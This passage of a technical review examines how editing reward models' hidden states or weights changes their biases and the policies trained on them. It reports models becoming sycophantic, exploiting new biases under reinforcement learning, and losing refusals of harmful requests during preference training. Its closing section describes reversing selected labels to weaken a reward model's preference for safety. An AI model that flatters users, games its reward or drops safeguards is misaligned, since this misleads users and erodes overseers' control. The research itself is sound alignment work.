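### Matching edits to a dataset

*BiasReducer* chooses which of the seven possible edits to apply to each new dataset. It ranks the properties by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how far each edit would move the scores, then adds the two ranks. It applies either the top edit alone or up to four edits in sequence. It needs the answers and their original scores, but no preference labels. On one benchmark, the chosen set included the most helpful single edit in 30 of 35 cases, or 86%. Picking four of the seven at random would include it 57%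 of the time.

Averaged over five reward models, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose as follows:

| Benchmark | Unedited | Fine-tuned instead | One edit | Up to four edits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

Editing the head did better on average than fine-tuning the reward model on preference data designed to counter bias, and it required no retraining. However, fine-tuning did better for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench.

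The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which the researchers built from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. The benchmark therefore shows that the edits weakened a preference for long, formatted answers, but it can't distinguish an unbiased model from one that now penalizes length. RM-Bench-Hard is also one-sided, since its better answer always has the plainer style. Neither benchmark tests cases in which the longer or better-formatted answer should win.

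### Suppressing features in earlier layers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested both cases. They targeted formatting in Markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold text and lists. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the markup, so that each pair had the same words. They ran both versions through the reward model and used ready-made SAEs to translate the hidden states of its first ten layers into features. A feature ranked highly if it was more active on the formatted version and the difference was consistent across pairs. They kept the top ten features across all ten layers. Most of the top 100 candidates were in the second to fourth layers, and the highest-ranked ones responded to markup such as list markers and the asterisks that produce bold text.

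When the reward model scores a new answer, the method intercepts the hidden state $h$, computes its features $z = E(h)$, sets the selected ones to zero and passes on the decoder's reconstruction:

$$h' = D(z^{(0)}), \qquad z^{(0)}_j = 0 \ \text{for each selected feature } j.$$

Multiplying a feature by a constant between zero and one would weaken it, and multiplying it by a constant above one would strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with feature weights in the head. Here, the rest of the network then processes the edited state, so the score does not change in simple proportion to the constant, and the effect has to be measured.

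The reconstruction also introduces errors. The SAEs were trained on the base language model, not on the reward models, and beyond the tenth layer their errors grow by orders of magnitude. Even in the first ten layers, passing a hidden state through an SAE without removing any features changed the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points. Subtracting only the contributions of the selected features would avoid most of this error.

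Across six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and lowered it by 5.1 points on the Easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point where both answers had the same style, and overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy fell on Easy pairs because the edit removed a shortcut. This is plausible, since the models had been getting some of those pairs right for the wrong reason. The edited models still averaged 83% on Easy pairs and 54% on Hard ones, so much of the style bias remains.

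The method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma, where accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. It worked on a different bias, toward politeness, as well. Adding polite phrases to the rejected answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

Reusing one model's features in another was riskier. Features found in a Skywork model raised accuracy on Hard pairs in all five other Llama-based models. In one of them, Tulu, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Reward models that share a base model seem to represent formatting similarly but rely on it to different degrees.

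Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit without SAEs, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states at each edited layer. Overall accuracy dropped to between 47.6% and 59.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the edit subtracts the same vector from every text, including plain ones with no formatting to remove, whereas a projection removes only as much of the property as a text contains. The edit also repeats the subtraction at layer after layer. In the Skywork model, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 88.9% to 20.8% while accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 47.3% to 81.5%. This looks like a reversed preference, as a strength well above 1 would produce. The same subtraction made just before a linear head would not change any ranking. A fair test of whether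 SAEs are necessary would compare them with projection at the same layers.

### Properties that resist removal

Removing a single direction doesn't eliminate some preferences. Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. On questions that the reward models got right without a suggestion, they favored a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers then computed a direction for agreeing with the user and removed it.

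The results were inconsistent. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong suggestions 36% of the time instead of 50%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it also agreed with correct suggestions only 37% of the time instead of 83%. On the maths questions it became more sycophantic, agreeing with wrong suggestions 89% of the time instead of 76%, and it still lost most of the benefit of correct ones.

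A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so using it can help a reward model score answers it couldn't otherwise judge. A useful correction would remove agreement with wrong suggestions and keep agreement with right ones, but the two are hard to tell apart from the hidden states. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to do this and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 depending on the reward model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

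Researchers can use the same test to check whether one direction captures a property. They train a classifier, remove its direction, and train another classifier on what remains. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the linearly readable information. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so one direction wasn't enough to capture length.

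Model style is the other property that Fein and colleagues class as resistant. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to a model resembles that model's own writing. Rewards correlated only weakly with this measure, with an average absolute correlation of about 0.1. However, all five reward models favoured text resembling the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. They argue that removing a single direction cannot eliminate this bias, because style is mixed with content and depends on the prompt.

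The evidence is weaker for style than for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues do not report rewards before and after a style edit. In their classifier test, removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, close to the pattern for the biases they call simple. Style may be hard to remove, but showing this would require an actual edit.

### What else changes

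Every edit risks damage outside its target. Fein and colleagues checked for such damage on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the corrections combined, and no correction lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points. Their statistical test treated losses under five points as acceptable, but five points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the test would pass some losses that developers care about.

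Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the combined edits shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 10.7 to 5.5, while accuracy stayed at 85.4%. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, however, halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A developer who swaps in an edited reward model without adjusting $\beta$ may therefore get a weaker training signal for everything, including properties nobody meant to edit.

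None of these edits targeted safety, and judgements about safety changed little or improved. With up to four edits, *BiasReducer* raised average accuracy on the safety pairs of RM-Bench-Hard from 84.7% to 89.8%, and accuracy fell in only one of the five models, by 0.3 points. In the work by Sun and colleagues, safety accuracy fell in all six main models, but by only 0.8 points on average. Separate safety figures are useful because a pooled accuracy budget can miss a large loss in one category. If a category makes up 5% of the held-out pairs, an edit could make the model misjudge a further 40% of that category and still stay within a two-point budget, provided that accuracy on the other pairs didn't change.

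### Choosing and training with the edited scores

Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, with the five reward models choosing among 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. Removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier statistical correction by Huang and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but left it at 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so length bias can still affect which answer is chosen even when the pooled correlation is close to zero.

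The effect on quality was mixed. A length-adjusted comparison favoured the edited model's chosen answers for four of the reward models and the unedited model's for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on maths questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but only because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average for the other four didn't change.

*BiasReducer* used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, which had shown the largest gains on two of the three benchmarks, for both best-of-N selection and policy training. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting answers. When the edited model chose among 16 answers from Qwen3-4B, the share rated unnecessarily wordy fell from 65% to 55%, and average quality rose from 4.84 to 4.97 out of 10. With 256 answers, the wordy share fell from 65% to 59% and average quality did not change.

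For policy training, the researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They trained each policy once with the original head and once with the edited one, keeping everything else the same:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
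| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited reward, sycophancy fell below its starting level in both policies, but wordiness fell below that level only in the Llama policy. The differences in wordiness are fairly large. On the 100 evaluation prompts, the differences in sycophancy amount to four answers for one policy and eight for the other. The judge also looked for specific faults, so it could have missed a policy that had started to exploit a different bias.

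## Does an edited reward change the model trained on it?

Correcting a reward model's rankings on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on its scores will behave differently. Theory gives a reason to expect a change and a formula for its size. Several research groups have also trained policies on deliberately altered rewards and measured the effects, but most added a term to the reward or changed the weights on its parts rather than editing a reward model's hidden states.

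### The best policy for a given reward

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The proof is short. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the training objective, $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

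$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The left-hand term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$. Researchers call multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ an exponential tilt.

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers flatter the user, flattering answers score one point more than other answers, and $\beta = 0.5$. The tilt multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$, from 1:9 to 7.4:9, which is a share of 45%. An edit that shrinks or reverses the margin has these effects:

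| Reward margin for flattery | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 4% |
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.5% |

Completely removing the preference returns flattery to its starting rate of 10%, and the reward has to penalise flattery to reduce it further. Very rare traits also stay rare under the tilt. With a margin of one point, a trait found in 1 of 10,000 answers rises to about 7 in 10,000.

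The table treats flattery as unrelated to everything else that the reward measures. When two traits are correlated, penalizing one also changes how often the other appears. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are long, and 40% of the long answers and 80% of the short ones sound confident. A one-point penalty on long answers reduces their share from 50% to 12%, which raises the share of confident answers from 60% to 75%.

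Editing a linear reward head is a special case of reward shaping, $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is any score for a trait and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For null-space projection, $s = p \cdot h$ and $\lambda = \alpha\,(w \cdot p)$. Experiments with shaped rewards are therefore relevant to edited reward models, even when $s$ comes from a different network.

### Four ways to change what training teaches

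Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, build on the exponential tilt by treating the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept, so that removing a term removes one factor from the tilt. This assumes the concepts are statistically independent. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo models. They fine-tune the model on Dolci's example answers, then train it with DPO on Dolci's preference pairs. DPO has no separate reward model, so they take trait scores and directions from the policy's hidden states.

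They compare four interventions:

- Reward shaping subtracts the trait's score from the reward. The score can be an SAE feature's activation, a projection onto a difference-of-means direction or the output of a linear classifier.
- Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the hidden states during training. The model then already tends to show the trait, so the training data has less left to teach. After training, the developer stops adding the direction.
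- Inoculation prompting does the same with words. The training prompts ask for the trait, and the prompts that users later send don't.
- Data filtering drops the examples, or the individual tokens, in which the trait explains the preference.

In DPO, the trait score enters the loss beside the policy's implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta + \lambda\, \Delta s).$$

$\Delta$ measures how far training has already moved the policy toward the chosen answer, and $\Delta s$ is the chosen answer's trait score minus the rejected one's. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero, so without the extra term each pair has a weight of $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$ in the policy's update. If the chosen answer shows much more of the trait, so that $\lambda \Delta s = 2$, the weight drops to 0.12. The policy learns less from that pair because the trait already accounts for the preference.

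### Predicting the effect of a preference dataset

To choose what to intervene on, Bhalla and colleagues also test which concepts separate chosen from rejected answers before any preference training. They run 259,842 Dolci pairs through the fine-tuned model and an SAE with about 65,000 features. Because an SAE can split one behaviour across many features, they group features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. To score a cluster on a pair, they count how many of its features fire on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens, subtract the same count for the rejected answer, and divide by the number of features in the cluster. If three of a cluster's four features pass the threshold in the chosen answer and one passes in the rejected answer, the score is 0.5.

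They then sort the pairs into groups whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer won, and compare each group's average with the average of all other pairs. If a group averages 0.30 on a cluster of refusal features and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is 0.25. They subtract the other pairs' average because chosen answers may activate more features in every group, for instance if they are longer. They keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

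This feature-conditioned test starts from concepts in the answers, while a prompt-conditioned test groups similar prompts and checks which concepts the chosen answers add or drop in each group. The prompt-conditioned test can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The feature-conditioned predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-conditioned predictions for 58%. The team attributes the gap to rare groups of prompts, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data and so barely affect the model.

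The 0.9 is impressive, but it covers only changes in clusters of SAE features, measured on prompts from the training dataset, for one model and one dataset. Identifying the behaviour behind a cluster is a separate step, in which GPT-5-mini describes the examples and a person checks them. Some of the most surprising behaviours also came from the weaker, prompt-conditioned test. The research took place at Goodfire, whose announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, leads with the 0.9 and invites readers to sign up for Silico, the product the company is building the method into. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so a test by outsiders on another dataset would be valuable.

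### Traits planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what a model should learn from ordinary data, so Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, each in a separate experiment: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show the trait. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they wrote new pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. Both stages were necessary because, as the arithmetic of the tilt suggests, preference training has little effect on a trait the starting policy almost never shows.

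The small amount of goblin data was enough to make the model trained on it bring up goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting then substantially reduced most of the planted traits. Filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality, which don't depend on particular words. The corrections were tested under favourable conditions, though, because the researchers knew what they had planted and computed each trait's direction from texts written for that purpose.

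Formatting was a harder test. Ordinary DPO on Dolci increases the use of bold text, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and em dashes, which are easy to count with a text search. Targeting one usually reduced the others too. Linear classifiers trained to detect one kind of formatting seem to have detected formatting in general. SAE features caused fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because the SAE splits bold text into several context-specific features and the intervention covered only some of them.

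### Safeguards lost in ordinary training

The feature-conditioned test also flagged pairs that train the model to comply with unsafe requests. In many of them, the request was framed as fiction, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected answer refused.

Bhalla and colleagues tested two Llama and two Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As predicted, the models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO, though nobody had set out to make them less safe. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that merely sound dangerous, so DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general. Their scores on general benchmarks rose, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have counted the training as a success. According to Goodfire, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3, so the problem isn't limited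 to Dolci.

To repair the damage, the researchers shaped the reward with a score for refusal. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning from the examples it removes, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can push refusals above their level before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues say that models trained on the shaped reward kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO. Goodfire describes the result more strongly, as a similar performance boost without the loss of safety.

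Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the effect of steering depended on which answers the researchers steered. Steering the chosen answers toward refusal weakened the refusal direction, so adding it to the trained model's hidden states had less effect than before. Steering the rejected answers worked better, because the model refuses in those answers and training on the data makes it less likely to refuse. Making refusal more likely there offsets this unwanted effect.

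In a second account of the safeguard result, Ai2 (2026) agrees that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities and made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and says that Goodfire traced part of the change to Dolci examples. Ai2's agreement matters because it built the dataset. However, its article describes Goodfire's experiments and reports none of its own, so it isn't a replication. The article also promotes Ai2's practice of publishing its data and intermediate models, which Goodfire needed to trace the change to particular examples.

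### Where the corrections failed

The prompt-conditioned test found four narrower behaviours. After DPO, the model invented more web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics. It praised users who proposed nonsensical physics theories. It became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. It also wrote more fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

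The researchers tried to prevent each of these during training. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented links more often than it had before DPO. DPO strengthened the fan fiction behaviour even though the researchers had removed matching examples from the preference data. The earlier fine-tuning data contained many more such stories, so other preference examples may have amplified a behaviour the model already had.

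General sycophancy was just as hard to reduce. The model was already quite sycophantic before DPO, which hardly changed that. Increasing $\lambda$ brought sycophancy back to roughly its earlier level but no lower, and very large values damaged general accuracy. Under the tilt formula, a strong enough penalty should have pushed sycophancy well below its starting level. Bhalla and colleagues think the data contained too little signal. This could explain the result, because the correction in the DPO loss acts through $\Delta s$, the difference between the two answers' trait scores. If both answers are equally sycophantic, the difference is zero and $\lambda$ has no effect.

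Playfulness was much easier to change. Rewarding it throughout DPO made the model more playful as the reward's weight grew, but its general capabilities declined roughly in proportion.

### Reweighting criteria written in words

A developer can also build the reward from readable criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Examples are overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts and giving excessively harsh feedback. Many items rarely applied in their experiments, so they used the 89 that varied enough or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights come from rankings the same model made using the constitution as a guide.

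This has the same form as a linear reward head, but each number has a written definition. However, a language model has to grade every answer on dozens of criteria, which takes more computation than the single pass a reward head needs.

Gaebler and colleagues changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned a model on those answers. They did this for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Only the weights changed between runs.

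Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made all three models more helpful but also more harmful, including on categories of harmful request that were not in the training data. This is partly because the researchers used only prompts from an existing safety dataset for which annotators had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe, so the two goals conflicted by design. The result still matters for anyone who edits rewards, because raising the weight on helpfulness was enough to make the models more harmful, even though nobody lowered the weight on avoiding harm.

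Other changes had narrower effects. Shifting weight between liberal and conservative arguments changed the models' political lean, including on topics outside the training data, but left their harmfulness fairly stable. Putting more weight on helpfulness, however, also made some models more liberal. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some models scored lower than before fine-tuning.

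Because the weights are readable, the researchers could also see that the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings put a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. They measured sycophancy by asking a model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The effect of training on poems and mathematical solutions carried over to arguments.

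Gaebler and colleagues' edit worked, whereas Bhalla and colleagues could barely change sycophancy. One likely reason is that Gaebler and colleagues deliberately generated candidate answers that differed in the traits of interest. Editing a reward can change how strongly a model shows a trait only if the answers being scored differ in that trait.

A rubric can also limit what a reward model learns from biased labels. When the researchers flipped preference labels to favor gender stereotypes in job recommendations, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, because its discrimination item measures whether a model treats men and women differently, not which group it favors.

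All of these policies learned from answers chosen from a fixed pool. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers and can find high-scoring ones that nobody anticipated. Gaebler and colleagues say their results do not show what happens under that stronger pressure, and that any behaviour missing from the rubric could become a way to raise the score.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

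*Reward Bias Substitution*, whose authors include three of the researchers behind the projection method of Fein and colleagues, tests a correction under reinforcement learning. The experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
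|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

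The proposed explanation is that hedging adds words and reward models already score answers without it higher, so under a length penalty, dropping hedges raises the reward in two ways. This fits the worked example in which a penalty on long answers made confident ones more common. However, the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may come directly from shorter answers, which would make it an ordinary overcorrection rather than a shift to another bias.

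The runs also show that the tilt formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. At the largest penalty, 34 extra tokens lowered the reward by 2.7 points. With $\beta = 0.02$, the formula predicts that the longer answers would almost disappear, but average length fell by only a sixth. GRPO usually rescales rewards among the answers to each prompt, so the formula's numbers don't apply exactly, and 600 training steps may not have brought the model close to the optimum.

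*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no benchmark that tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers can catch this kind of failure in general, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the edit and the test set the same and varies only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the edit succeeds cleanly, succeeds while strengthening another bias, swaps one bias for another, or overcorrects.

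In the worked example on length, 40% of long answers and 80% of short ones sound confident, so the length penalty raises the overall share of confident-sounding answers to 75%. If 60% of both had sounded confident, the share would have stayed at 60%. A benchmark with its own fixed answers would return the same score in both cases, because it doesn't measure what the policy tends to write.

Researchers can test how an edit affects the trained model by optimising policies on the original and edited rewards, then comparing their answers, including for biases the edit didn't target. The paper recommends checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two different starting policies. Best-of-N selection or a short training run is enough for this test, but it doesn't cover biases that researchers haven't chosen to measure.

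The same paper reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reports all of this evidence. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, twelve report better quality after optimisation but don't track the other biases, and thirteen don't measure quality after optimisation. *BiasReducer* comes closer because it tracked more than one bias, reporting less wordy and less sycophantic policies after training on an edited reward head.

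Related traits don't always move together, though. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict, answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy showed no significant change in the GRPO experiment, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty might increase it. Correlations between biases help identify traits that might shift, but testing whether they do requires training a policy.

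### Which features preference training changes

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examine the policy's internals. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), leaves a language model unchanged and trains a small adapter at one layer. The adapter raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each SAE feature. It learns from preference pairs through SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference copy of the policy. Everything the adapter learns is therefore a change to features that people can label.

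A language model sorted the features into categories, including style (formatting, punctuation, lists) and alignment (ethics, safety, honesty). The adapter increased the share of style features and reduced the share of alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off its changes to one category at a time. They also trained new adapters that couldn't touch style features at all:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
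|---|---|---|
| Alignment features, share of active features | 22.8% → 12.9% | 19.2% → 8.8% |
| Style features, share of active features | 19.4% → 49.5% | 11.7% → 41.7% |
| Preference loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment changes switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with style changes switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss after training without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

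In both models, the adapter relied more on style than on alignment. In the smaller model, switching off its style changes undid more than half of its reduction in loss, while switching off its alignment changes undid about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were about 20% and 6%. This supports the view that preference data rewards presentation, as Bhalla and colleagues also found for formatting in Dolci.

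The result is weaker evidence that preference training suppresses safety. The falling share of alignment features measures how often the adapter used them, but Ferrao and colleagues didn't test whether the models refused fewer harmful requests. The labels also agreed only moderately with human judgement. The adapter made the models perform much worse overall. The 9-billion-parameter model's win rate in a comparison of written answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school maths fell from 76% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because there was no KL penalty. Ordinary preference training usually leaves a model coherent, so it may rely on style less than this adapter did.

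Training without style features restored part of the quality, with win rates of 2.9% for the smaller model and 5.6% for the larger one. Scores on a truthfulness test rose by four points in the smaller model and slightly in the larger one. The larger model's loss ended at 2.62, close to the full adapter's 2.46 and well below the 3.21 from switching off style changes after training. When style features were unavailable from the start, the model learned to use other features that served the preference objective almost as well.

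## Can such edits stop a reward model from valuing safety?

Researchers have strengthened, weakened and even reversed the preference for safe answers in small reward models, mostly by changing the training labels or the examples the model reads. Two groups edited a named safety feature directly, and both only strengthened it. A third group weakened the preference for safety by switching off whole neurons rather than editing a named feature. None of them trained a policy on the altered scores and checked whether it had become less safe.

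### Strengthening one safety feature

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model, SARM, so that every SAE feature has its own weight in the reward. They trained the SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that represent the meaning of a passage rather than single words. They then discarded the later layers, froze the SAE's encoder, and trained the earlier layers and a new reward head on a standard set of preference pairs. The interpretable design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion. The score fell to 68.4 when a random encoder replaced the trained one.

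For their safety edit, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature whose activity best separated chosen from rejected answers in a set of safety comparisons. Increasing its weight raised the scores of chosen answers to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged, including those of rejected answers to the same prompts. They show this in plots but don't report the average shift or the accuracy after the edit, so it isn't clear how many rankings changed.

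The selectivity follows from the design. If the weight $w_i$ of feature $i$ changes by $\Delta w_i$, the score of a text changes by

$$\Delta r = \Delta w_i \, z_i,$$

which is zero wherever the feature's activation $z_i$ is zero. Lowering the weight, which nobody tested, would therefore move the same answers down by as much as an equal increase moves them up.

Even without a safety feature, harmful answers could still score below refusals, because SARM also penalises them separately. The published examples include five features with negative weights, for derogatory language, harmful advice, violence, instructions for illegal acts and illegal risk-taking. Suppose a refusal earns one point from a safety feature, and a harmful answer loses 0.8 points through each of two harm features. The gap is 2.6 points, and the refusal should win 93% of comparisons. Without the safety feature, the gap falls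 to 1.6 points, and the refusal should win 83%.

### Using safety features to choose training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, got much larger changes, though by a less direct route. (Three of them also worked on SARM, so the two studies aren't independent.) They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and fitted an SAE with 16,384 features to the hidden states. Each feature then gets a score

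$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C},$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the feature's total activation on chosen answers, $h_i^{-}$ is the total on rejected ones, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^{+} + h_i^{-}$ over all features. The constant stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With $C = 100$, totals of 300 and 100 give 0.40, while totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.02.

GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team kept 32 that received a 5. On 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. A high rating shows that a feature concerns safety, but not whether it represents safe or harmful content. The top-ranked feature is more active in the chosen answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. The mismatch may arise because a refusal to write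 a discriminatory joke also mentions discrimination.

Shi and colleagues then scored every preference pair by how much more the chosen answer showed the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. A low score suggests a wrong or uninformative label. To clean the data, they removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. They also ran the opposite experiment, using the same features to choose a small share of labels to reverse, never more than one in twenty. For comparison, they reversed as many labels at random, or chose them by the gap between the two answers' rewards. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, with the best result for cleaning and the heaviest corruption tested:

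| Training data | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Cleaned with safety features | 94.2% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Corrupted at random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Corrupted by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Corrupted with safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The last row shows the clearest selective loss in any of these studies. Safety accuracy fell by about 20 points, while chat accuracy didn't fall. The corrupted reward models valued safety less but still ranked the safer answer first in most comparisons, and safety accuracy never dropped below 63% in any variant tested on the smaller model. The benefit of cleaning is less certain, since removing pairs at random gave the smaller model safety accuracies ranging from 91.2% to 93.0%.

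The features were used only to select the labels, and the reward model was then trained afresh, so none of this is a latent edit. Training can change the model's hidden states as well as its head. Deleting the 32 directions from a finished model might have a much smaller effect, or might also damage chat performance.

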